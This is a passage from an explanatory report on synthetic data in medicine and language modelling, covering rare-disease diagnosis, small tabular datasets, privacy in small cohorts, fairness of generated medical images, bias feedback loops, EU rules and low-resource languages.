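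Accuracy kept rising with more synthetic cases per disease, at least up to 30, but slowly. It grew in proportion to the number of cases raised to the power 0.082, so 30 times as many cases gave about 1.3 times the accuracy. Accuracy also improved for diseases without any synthetic cases, so part of the gain came from general practice at diagnosis rather than knowledge of particular diseases.

The full model did better than the other open models on private records from four hospitals. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its five suggestions included the right disease for 66.9% of patients, against 62.1% for the runner-up. These results are stronger evidence than the scores on published cases, which might have been in the underlying language model's training data. In a randomised trial, doctors with RaDaR and internet search diagnosed 49% of test cases correctly, compared with 28% for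 doctors with internet search alone. But when their diagnoses were wrong, doctors with RaDaR were highly confident 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The trial tested the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the synthetic cases.

Chen and colleagues had to leave out nearly 2,000 rare diseases because nobody has recorded their signs well enough. Orphanet's entries summarise patients whom doctors have already described. A generator can reproduce that knowledge in synthetic patients, but it cannot supply knowledge of a disease that nobody has described.

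A generator with no outside knowledge can still help a classifier by smoothing the data. Suppose four of the 40 patients are women over 60, and three of them have seizures. A flexible classifier may learn a seizure rate of 75% for older women. A generator fitted to all 40 patients will probably give a figure closer to 30%, and a classifier trained on its output will learn that figure. The result is biased if older women really do have more seizures, but it depends much less on chance. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the benefit of augmentation as this trade of lower variance for higher bias. It also finds that the gain levels off, because more samples do not remove the generator's errors.

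A simpler classifier would also smooth the data. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tested image classifiers using synthetic images from generators trained only on the classifiers' own training images. The synthetic images raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and traditional augmentation matched most of the largest gains.

### Tests on patients the models had not seen

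Researchers have to test whether synthetic patients help by using real patients whose data trained neither the generator nor the classifier. All photographs of the same child must therefore go into either the training set or the test set. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) describes a careful design for recognising ten genetic disorders from 1,847 photographs of faces. The training and test images come from different patients, synthetic faces go only into training, and the researchers check every synthetic face for close resemblance to a test photograph.

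Having few patients limits even a carefully designed study. *Pathology-informed Generative Adversarial Network Augmentation Improves Classification of Peripheral Nerve Sheath Tumors* reports a gain from synthetic images of perineurioma, a rare nerve tumour, but the study had only 30 patients. The researchers scored many small tissue patches from each patient, and could not calculate a reliable confidence interval because patches from the same person resemble each other. They also did not test on patients from another hospital.

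Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, trained six image models to recognise 103 rare childhood conditions from faces. They compared training on real photographs with training on synthetic ones, which a diffusion model had made from the real training photographs. They tested the models only on other real photographs, where random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

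| Model | Real photographs only | Best result with synthetic only | With 10,000 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| DenseNet169 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.7% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Swin-T | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.3% |

The paper calls the two kinds of training comparable. Synthetic images gave better results for three of the six models, but a clinic would pick the best model of each kind, and the best one trained on real photographs scored 15.9%, against 13.3% for the best one trained on synthetic images. The middle column also overstates the synthetic results, because it shows the best of five dataset sizes, chosen by their scores on the test photographs.

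Accuracy fell in every model when the synthetic set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 face images. The researchers had ranked the images by their resemblance to real patients and used the most similar first, so the last 2,000 were the least realistic.

For these data, the answer to the title's question is therefore fairly clearly no. Even the "synthetic alone" method needs patients, because the generator learned each condition from real photographs.

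Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, ran a larger test on tables of health records. They took 13 big datasets, treated each as if it had only 50 or 350 records, and kept 10,000 other real records for testing. Most of the diseases were common, but the shortage of records was realistic. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

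Synthetic records from language models raised the AUC of boosted decision trees by 0.076 when there were 50 real records, but by only 0.008 when there were 350. Another classifier, TabPFN, gained 0.009 and 0.001, neither statistically significant, but still beat the boosted trees trained with synthetic records. Synthetic data did help TabPFN in pretraining, when its developers trained it on a huge collection of artificial prediction problems.

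For TabPFN, copying randomly chosen real records worked as well as any generator. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the gains come from a larger sample and not from new patterns, and they recommend plain copying. But TabPFN had gained little from synthetic records, and they did not test copying on boosted trees, where synthetic records clearly helped. They also used 10,000 real validation records to choose how many synthetic ones to add. A hospital with 50 patients could not do this, but they found that cross-validation within a small dataset gave similar results.

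A classifier can learn little about an outcome that is rare in its training data. In a study of 5,831 people in rural Korea, only 48 had had a stroke, so a model that never predicts one is right 99.2% of the time. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained on the real records detected no strokes. Classifiers trained on records from a GAN detected some, but were less accurate overall. Adding synthetic stroke patients to the real records did not reliably help. Each test set held about five strokes, so detecting one more raised the detection rate by about 20 percentage points.

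A developer can make a similar trade without synthetic patients, by giving each stroke patient about 120 times the usual weight in training or by lowering the score at which the model raises an alarm. Synthetic patients should have to do better than these methods, and some researchers do test them against such alternatives. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* describes tests in which every model, with or without synthetic images, also trained on scans with simple alterations and extra copies of scans from the rarer class.

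When real patients are plentiful, adding synthetic ones does not seem to improve predictions. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* found that real and synthetic records together predicted no better than real records alone. Synthetic images can be good replacements for real ones, though. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images of leukaemia with synthetic ones, a tenth at a time, and accuracy on real test patients stayed stable. This is useful to a hospital that cannot share its images, although it does not make the test more accurate.

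### SYNTHIA and the regulators

SYNTHIA is a European project that develops and tests synthetic medical data. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it covers lung cancer, breast cancer, multiple myeloma, a type of lymphoma, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, and plans to produce a framework for evaluating synthetic data. Its most direct account of a rare disease, *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most* (June 2026), describes a study by the company TRAIN of β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that is not among those six.

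TRAIN trained a GAN inside the secure system of a patient registry, so no records left the hospital. The synthetic patients reproduced the survival curves and the effects of risk factors in the original data, and none was identical to a real patient. SYNTHIA also says that synthetic patients could substantially increase statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect. That claim has the same flaw as the interval from 29% to 31%. Matching the original survival curves shows that the synthetic data resemble the registry, but they contain no more evidence than the small registry they were generated from.

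In a drug trial, the error could make a drug appear to work when the evidence is too weak. Suppose 19 of 40 patients recover on a new drug and 12 of 40 recover without it. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing, is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the company replaces the 40 untreated patients with 4,000 synthetic ones modelled on them and counts these as real patients, the p-value falls to about 0.03.

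Regulators accept comparison patients from outside a trial in some cases. The US Food and Drug Administration has published guidance on them, and a review by Wang and others found 18 EMA-approved cancer drugs whose evidence included such patients. People sometimes call them a synthetic control arm, but they are real people from earlier trials or hospital records, so their acceptance isn't evidence that regulators would accept patients generated by a network.

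There do not yet seem to be comparable rules for generated patients. Mattia Delleani, TRAIN's founding engineer, says in SYNTHIA's article that clinical use depends on proper validation and regulatory guidelines. According to CORDIS, another EU project combined checks of privacy, accuracy, usefulness and fairness into a single procedure, and its remaining work includes talks with regulators.

### Privacy in a small cohort

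Mendes and colleagues write that synthetic data contain no real personal data and can be shared without strict privacy rules, but they later acknowledge a risk of re-identification. Itan and Itan warn that synthetic data are not automatically anonymous. Their warning is justified, especially for rare diseases, because a generator trained on 40 patients can come close to memorising them, and a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may be recognisable from a few details. Even learning that someone was in the dataset can reveal their diagnosis.

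Synthetic data can expose real patients even when it contains no exact copies of their records. If a synthetic patient differs from a real one only by a month of age, a neighbour could still recognise the person. A stricter test than looking for copies is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given person was in its training data. In the Korean study, such attacks did no better than guessing on average, but Kim and colleagues found uneven exposure among people with unusual records, which an average over 5,831 people can easily hide.

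Differential privacy formally guarantees that adding or removing any one patient changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the hospital chooses ε and smaller values protect more. Suppose ε is 1, and without a certain girl's record the chance that a synthetic dataset contains her rare combination of symptoms is 1 in 1,000. With her record, the chance is at most 2.7 in 1,000. This protects her privacy, but it also means the synthetic data will almost certainly leave out her combination of symptoms, which may be the one doctors most need to see.

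Privacy noise also distorts common features when the cohort is small. To publish a count under differential privacy with ε = 0.5, a standard method adds random noise with a typical size of 2.8 patients. This hardly matters for 1,200 patients out of 4,000, but for 12 out of 40 it is an error of 7 percentage points, about as large as the sampling error. The analyst has to allow for both errors. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) found that methods that treat synthetic records as real give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

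Hospitals can also learn from each other's patients without generating synthetic ones. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own records and sends only the model's updates to a central server, which combines them. Thongprayoon and colleagues note that the hospitals have to record their data in the same way, and that they often add further safeguards to the updates. Because the extra patients are real, a confidence interval that counts them is valid. If five hospitals with 40 patients each pooled their seizure data and 30% of the 200 patients had seizures, the 95% confidence interval would run from 24% to 36%.

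## Synthetic data for underrepresented groups

A group can be rare in a dataset without being rare in the population. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, describes a researcher who finds that people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of a dataset but 15% of the population. Unlike patients with a rare disease, these people are common enough that the researcher could recruit more of them, though generating synthetic records is quicker and cheaper.

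Suppose the dataset has 10,000 records, 50 of them from deprived areas. If the researcher adds s synthetic people, the group reaches its proper share when

(50 + s) / (10,000 + s) = 0.15,

which gives s ≈ 1,706. The balanced dataset then has 1,756 records from deprived areas. About 97% of them are synthetic, and there are 35 records for each real person.

A sample of 50 people gives limited information about a population. If a condition affects 2% of people in deprived areas, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 has it. If ten of them have diabetes, the true share in the population could be from about 9% to 31%. The sample is probably also unrepresentative, because people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have records.

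Balancing can still help a model, because a group that makes up 0.5% of the data hardly affects the average error that training minimises. But as with the Korean stroke patients, the researcher could get the same effect by giving each of the 50 real people a weight of 35.

### Three kinds of medical image

The best evidence that synthetic examples can do better than extra weight comes from a Google team's paper, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024). The team trained diffusion models on medical images and used the generated images to train diagnostic classifiers. They tested each classifier on new images from the places that supplied its training data and on images from elsewhere, and measured the fairness gap, the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups.

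| | Lymph node samples | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Hospitals | Men and women | Men and women |
| Unlabelled images from the outside test sites in the generator's training | No | No | Yes |
| Synthetic share of the classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Relative gain over the plain baseline | 48.5% in accuracy | 5.2% in AUC | 27.3% in detection of high-risk conditions |
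| Fall in the fairness gap | 30 percentage points | 0.031 | 0.044 |

In the lymph node task, a classifier looked for breast cancer cells in small patches of tissue. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a model trained at one hospital may fail at another. The team kept all the labels from one hospital but only 100 or 1,000 labelled patches from each of two others. The generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the same three hospitals. The 48.5% gain is over a model trained without any altered images. A model trained with simple random changes of colour, a standard remedy for differences in staining, was only 3.2% behind the best synthetic version. (The article's text puts the fall in the gap at 20 points and its summary table at 30.)

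For the chest X-rays, the generator and classifier were both trained on 201,055 images from one American collection, CheXpert, and the outside test used 17,723 images from another. The baselines included two kinds of pretraining, several kinds of random image alteration and a training method designed for unbalanced data. In the outside test, the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, implying a drop from about 0.07 to 0.04. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7%, but the team could measure it only within CheXpert, where some racial groups have only about 30 test patients, so the difference between the best and worst groups depends partly on chance.

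The skin classifier chose among 27 conditions, three of them high-risk cancers such as melanoma. Its labelled images came from the United States, and the outside tests used images from Australia and Colombia. In the hardest version, the training set included at most 100 images from the underrepresented sex. When the generator could produce images for a chosen diagnosis and sex, the classifier detected 63.5% more of the high-risk cases in the Australian images than the baseline did, and the gap between the sexes shrank 7.5-fold. Repeating training images from the rarer group narrowed the gap only slightly, and this is the comparison that matters most for the weighting argument.

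Three dermatologists each reviewed 488 of the synthetic skin images and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists looking at real images.

### Where the gain came from

The X-ray result is surprising because Ktena and colleagues did not instruct the generator to produce more images of women or Black patients. They specified only the diagnosis, in the same proportions as in the real data. Something other than filling gaps in the data must therefore have narrowed the differences between groups.

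Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that Ktena's method worked because the generator had learned from outside sources, including unlabelled images from the places where the classifier would be used. This fits the skin results but not the X-ray results, where the generator was trained on no images from the test site and its only extra data was images with uncertain labels from the same collection.

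Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images are unusually typical examples of a condition. In more than 15,000 real skin images, they found only five that clinicians had labelled melanoma with high confidence, whereas the generator could produce many clear cases. A classifier trained on clear cases may rely less on misleading clues. For example, if most melanoma photographs show light skin, a model can learn to treat light skin as a sign of melanoma. Relying on such clues does the most harm to people who look different from the majority, so reducing it could narrow the gap between groups even without data from more people.

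### Later tests on chest X-rays

The closest follow-up is a much larger chest X-ray study by a Stanford-led group. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator, RoentGen-v2, to follow prompts that give a patient's age, sex, race and findings. They used it to generate 565,154 images, in which Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients were represented far more evenly than in the 66,760 real ones. Images of Asian patients rose 40-fold, from 2,452 to 97,903.

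Mixing these images with the real ones did not improve the classifier's performance at the Boston hospital that had supplied the real data. Pretraining on the synthetic images and then training on the real ones raised the average AUC there from 0.772 to 0.798, and also raised it on all four outside collections.

The effect on fairness was less consistent. The table shows the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups, defined by sex and race or by sex and age.

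| Test images | Groups | Gap, real images only | Gap, synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (the Boston hospital) | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 |

Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model labels as healthy. The gap in underdiagnosis between groups fell in every test, by 19.3% on average. This is probably the more important result for patients, since a missed diagnosis can delay treatment.

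However, the largest increase in images did not bring the clearest benefit. Asian women were the only one of the eight groups defined by sex and race that did not improve significantly at the Boston hospital. Asian patients were also the hardest to generate. A separate classifier checked whether each image matched the race in its prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts that failed repeatedly. Race accounted for nearly all of these failures. A filter like this favours chest images that the classifier readily labels as Asian, which may be less varied than those of real Asian patients. Kulynych and colleagues cite a warning that synthetic data for small groups can turn into "caricatures".

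Other recent results are mostly positive. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports racial gaps in AUC of 0.013 to 0.014 for two models trained on synthetic images, against 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. The age gap, 0.017, was within the range for models trained on real images. *FairGen* (2026) covers skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays, and finds that gaps narrowed mainly because scores rose for the lower-scoring group. In one comparison, the score for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74. A gap can also narrow because scores fall for the higher-scoring group, which benefits neither group.

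Generators can also work poorly for the groups they are supposed to help. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes evidence that image generators produce too few images of darker skin and that some of their skin images are unreliable for diagnosis. Ktena and colleagues had no skin tone labels for their outside test sets, so they could check fairness across skin tones only on the American images.

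### Too few people to test on

Groups with little training data usually have little test data too. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in one group and 70% in another. A study needs about 290 ill people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a test set includes 50 people from deprived areas, only ten of whom have diabetes, and the model finds eight of those ten, its true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%.

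Developers turn to synthetic data because they have little real data from a group, so they also can't tell whether the synthetic data helped. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They think the method can work when a developer has hundreds of real examples for testing but not the thousands needed for training. Ktena's skin experiments fit this case because the team had plenty of images and deliberately removed some of them.

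Some researchers therefore propose generating the test patients too. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares tests on synthetic chest X-rays with tests on real ones. The AUC for each sex, race and age group differed between CompDiff's images and real ones by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.069 for RoentGen-v2. The smaller difference is still twice the 0.013 by which Moroianu's method narrowed the racial gap on CheXpert, and it comes from a single classifier. The synthetic cohorts also gave narrower estimates for rare combinations of traits, but this precision is false, as it was with the 4,000 invented patients, because the generator had seen few real people with those combinations.

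### When the records themselves are wrong

Balancing the number of people in each group does not correct errors in their records. Suppose 30% of people have a disease in both deprived and better-off areas. Doctors have diagnosed 80% of those who are ill in better-off areas but only 50% in deprived ones, where people wait longer for tests. The records then show the disease in 24% of people in better-off areas and 15% in deprived ones.

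A generator that learns these patterns perfectly will give a diagnosis to 15% of its synthetic people from deprived areas. The balanced dataset has 1,756 people from deprived areas, of whom about 260 have a diagnosis and about 260 more are ill but recorded as healthy.

Balancing can make the model worse in this case. A model trained on the original 10,000 records learns almost entirely from better-off people, so it will probably estimate the risk for someone from a deprived area at around 24%. After balancing, it has enough examples to learn the difference between the groups and lowers its estimate to 15%, further from the true figure of 30%. Checking the model against the test records would not reveal the mistake, because they contain the same missed diagnoses and would make the balanced model look more accurate than the old one.

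As a partial answer, *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes generators that satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, so they can produce fair synthetic data from unfair real data. A developer could require the same disease rate in both groups, which would be right in this example. But if the disease really were more common in deprived areas, the same requirement would hide the difference. The developer has to know which case applies, and the records do not show it. Re-examining 200 people from deprived areas would, because it would give the true rate to within about six percentage points.

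### Bias that grows from one model to the next

Wrong labels can do more damage when models learn from each other. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) extended the replacing experiment, in which each generator trains only on its predecessor's output, to study the effect on minority groups. They trained a classifier at each step, and in some chains each classifier labelled the next one's training data. They used coloured images of digits, with colour standing in for demographic group, and two collections of face photographs.

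On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group disappeared from the generated images within ten generations. A consistent bias can shrink a large group that fast, but sampling noise alone would not. If each generator halves the odds of producing someone from a group that starts at 40%, the group's share falls to 25%, then 14%, then 8%, and is below 0.3% after eight generations.

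Classifiers also deteriorated when each one learned from the previous one's labels, even though image quality stayed the same. On the digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gap in error rates between groups widened. On FairFace, a collection of face images balanced by race, a gender classifier fell to chance level within ten generations, but this result is harder to interpret because its accuracy started at only 57%.

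A developer could easily miss this decline, because it appeared only when Wyllie and colleagues scored the classifiers against the original labels. When they scored each classifier against labels from the one before it, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups had nearly identical error rates.

Language models can deteriorate in a similarly hidden way. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) used a collection of short biographies to test models that repeatedly trained on their own text. Differences between demographic groups grew even while perplexity improved, so a developer judging collapse by average loss would have seen no problem.

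Wyllie and colleagues propose a correction called STAR, which builds each training batch to a quota. For a batch of 100 images, it draws a pool of 125, labels each by group and class, and tries to pick 25 from each of the four combinations. If the pool has too few of any combination, random images fill the remaining places. The idea comes from algorithmic reparation, a proposal to use models to make up for past discrimination, not just to treat groups equally.

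The size of the pool limits how much STAR can raise a group's share in one step. A combination that makes up 8% of the pool supplies 10 images, so its share of the batch rises only from 8% to 10%. If each new generator reproduces the share it was trained on, the group's share rises to 12.5% in the next batch and reaches the full 25% after six generations. But if each generator loses more than a fifth of the group, its share falls despite the correction.

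In the experiments, STAR usually reduced unfairness, and applying it to the generators worked better than applying it only to the classifiers. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few faces of people who were not white, leaving few to select for the quota. Repeatedly selecting the same scarce group also exposes it to more labelling errors. Making half of each batch real images slowed the damage more reliably. However, the supply of real data can shrink too, because people tend to stop using a system that serves them badly.

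### Baggio's objections

Baggio argues that synthetic data may make bias worse without anyone noticing, and that medicine shouldn't adopt it for underserved groups before researchers can measure the harm.

She argues that the generator learns from records that contain few people from underserved groups and that reflect unequal treatment, such as later admission of Black patients to intensive care. Because nobody can trace how a neural network produces a synthetic patient, nobody can tell whether it has strengthened these patterns. She adds that models do badly outside the range of their training data, and cites weather models that were trained on weak cyclones and could not predict strong ones. She acknowledges that healthcare researchers have not studied this limitation enough.

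Baggio considers the objection that statisticians have long filled in missing values with estimates. She replies that researchers have tested this practice in more than 1,500 publications and routinely check whether a different method changes the result, while no such tradition exists for synthetic patients. Another objection is that if nobody can trace the bias, nobody can know that it has grown. Baggio accepts this but says the uncertainty is itself a problem when mistakes could harm patients.

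Opacity seems to be the weaker part of her case. Wyllie and colleagues measured growing bias, and Ktena and colleagues measured shrinking gaps, without looking inside any network. A completely transparent method would also fail if it started from 50 unrepresentative people. The lack of real test patients and trustworthy labels supports her conclusion better, because without them no one can check the results.

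Baggio also worries that a balanced dataset looks fair. A doctor who hears that 15% of the records come from deprived areas may assume that the model works for those patients. Ktena and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that realistic images could make people overconfident in a system. One simple remedy would be to report how many real people are behind each group, which here is 50.

Baggio also argues that synthetic data raises consent problems for two groups of real people, even though the synthetic patients do not exist. People whose records train the generator should know that the model will use them to represent others, including people they may barely resemble. Patients whose care depends on the resulting model should know that it learned partly from invented people. She thinks neither group can give informed consent, because doctors cannot explain how the generator works.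 People who already face language barriers, poor education or mistrust of medicine are at the greatest disadvantage.

Synthetic data also raises the question of who decides how a group is represented. People a hospital recruits from a deprived area can describe their own lives, refuse to answer or leave the study, whereas a generator makes up answers for such people without asking them. Baggio again considers the comparison with filling in missing values, since estimating the race of someone who declined to give it also overrides their choice. She replies that those people at least agreed to take part in the research, and that one questionable practice does not justify another on a larger scale.

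Some of this criticism applies to any medical model, because patients rarely understand how those work either. The objection about representation is more specific to synthetic data, and better technology would not remove it, because even a perfectly accurate generator would be used to represent people who had no say in it.

Finally, Baggio fears that synthetic data will reduce the pressure to recruit real people. She thinks a false impression of inclusion may be worse than an acknowledged gap, because it draws money and attention away from removing the barriers that keep people out. Defenders can answer that underserved groups are hard to reach and that an imperfect attempt to include them is better than none. Baggio gives no evidence that synthetic data has reduced the pressure to recruit, and Ktena and colleagues say it should only complement further data collection. But her fear is plausible,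 since saving money is one of the main reasons for using synthetic data.

Researchers also needn't recruit as many real people as there are synthetic ones. Recruiting 200 more people from deprived areas, for 250 in all, would cut the typical error in an estimated disease rate of 30% from 6.5 percentage points to 2.9, while adding the 1,706 synthetic people would not reduce it.

### Synthetic data in the EU's rules on bias

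European law gives synthetic data a role in detecting bias as well as in training. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which is among the sensitive data EU law protects most strictly. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.

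The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, put this permission in a new Article 4a. The law firm DLA Piper lists the condition about synthetic data among the safeguards developers must meet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the permission now extends beyond high-risk systems, and developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

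The condition protects privacy, but it is hard to apply because a developer can show that synthetic data are good enough to find a bias only by comparing them with real data on the same groups. In the example of missed diagnoses, a test on synthetic patients would find nothing wrong, because the generator would copy the error. The condition depends on whether other data can achieve the purpose effectively, so a developer whose synthetic data come from the records under suspicion has a good argument that those data cannot.

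### Languages with little text

Speakers of many languages are underrepresented in a different way, because little of what they say or write reaches the web. Sundanese, for example, has more than 30 million speakers in Indonesia but far less online text than Indonesian. Developers can create training text in such a language by translating English text or having a large model write in the language directly.

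*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods with human writing. Its dataset contains about 4,500 common-sense questions in each of the two languages, some written by people and some by models. Adapting English questions automatically worked less well for Sundanese than for Indonesian. Questions written directly by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo showed adequate general knowledge in both languages but less cultural depth than those written by people. The Sundanese questions also had more fluency errors. The study does not show how well a model would learn from the questions.

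The results fit the pattern in medicine. A large model brings in outside knowledge, so the text it translates or generates can teach a student model a great deal about physics or cooking. That text teaches much less about life in West Java, because the large model's training data contained little about it. Even a perfect translation of a question about what to serve with a Thanksgiving turkey can be useless to someone in Bandung.

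Fluency errors are more dangerous in a small language because there is less real text to outweigh them. Suppose a language has ten million words on the web. At the rate reported for 2024, OpenAI's models wrote that many words in about nine seconds. A single website publishing that much synthetic text could double the amount of text in the language, and half of the language's text in the next crawl would then be synthetic. Native speakers can act as the verifier, since they can tell a natural sentence from a clumsy one even when no program can.
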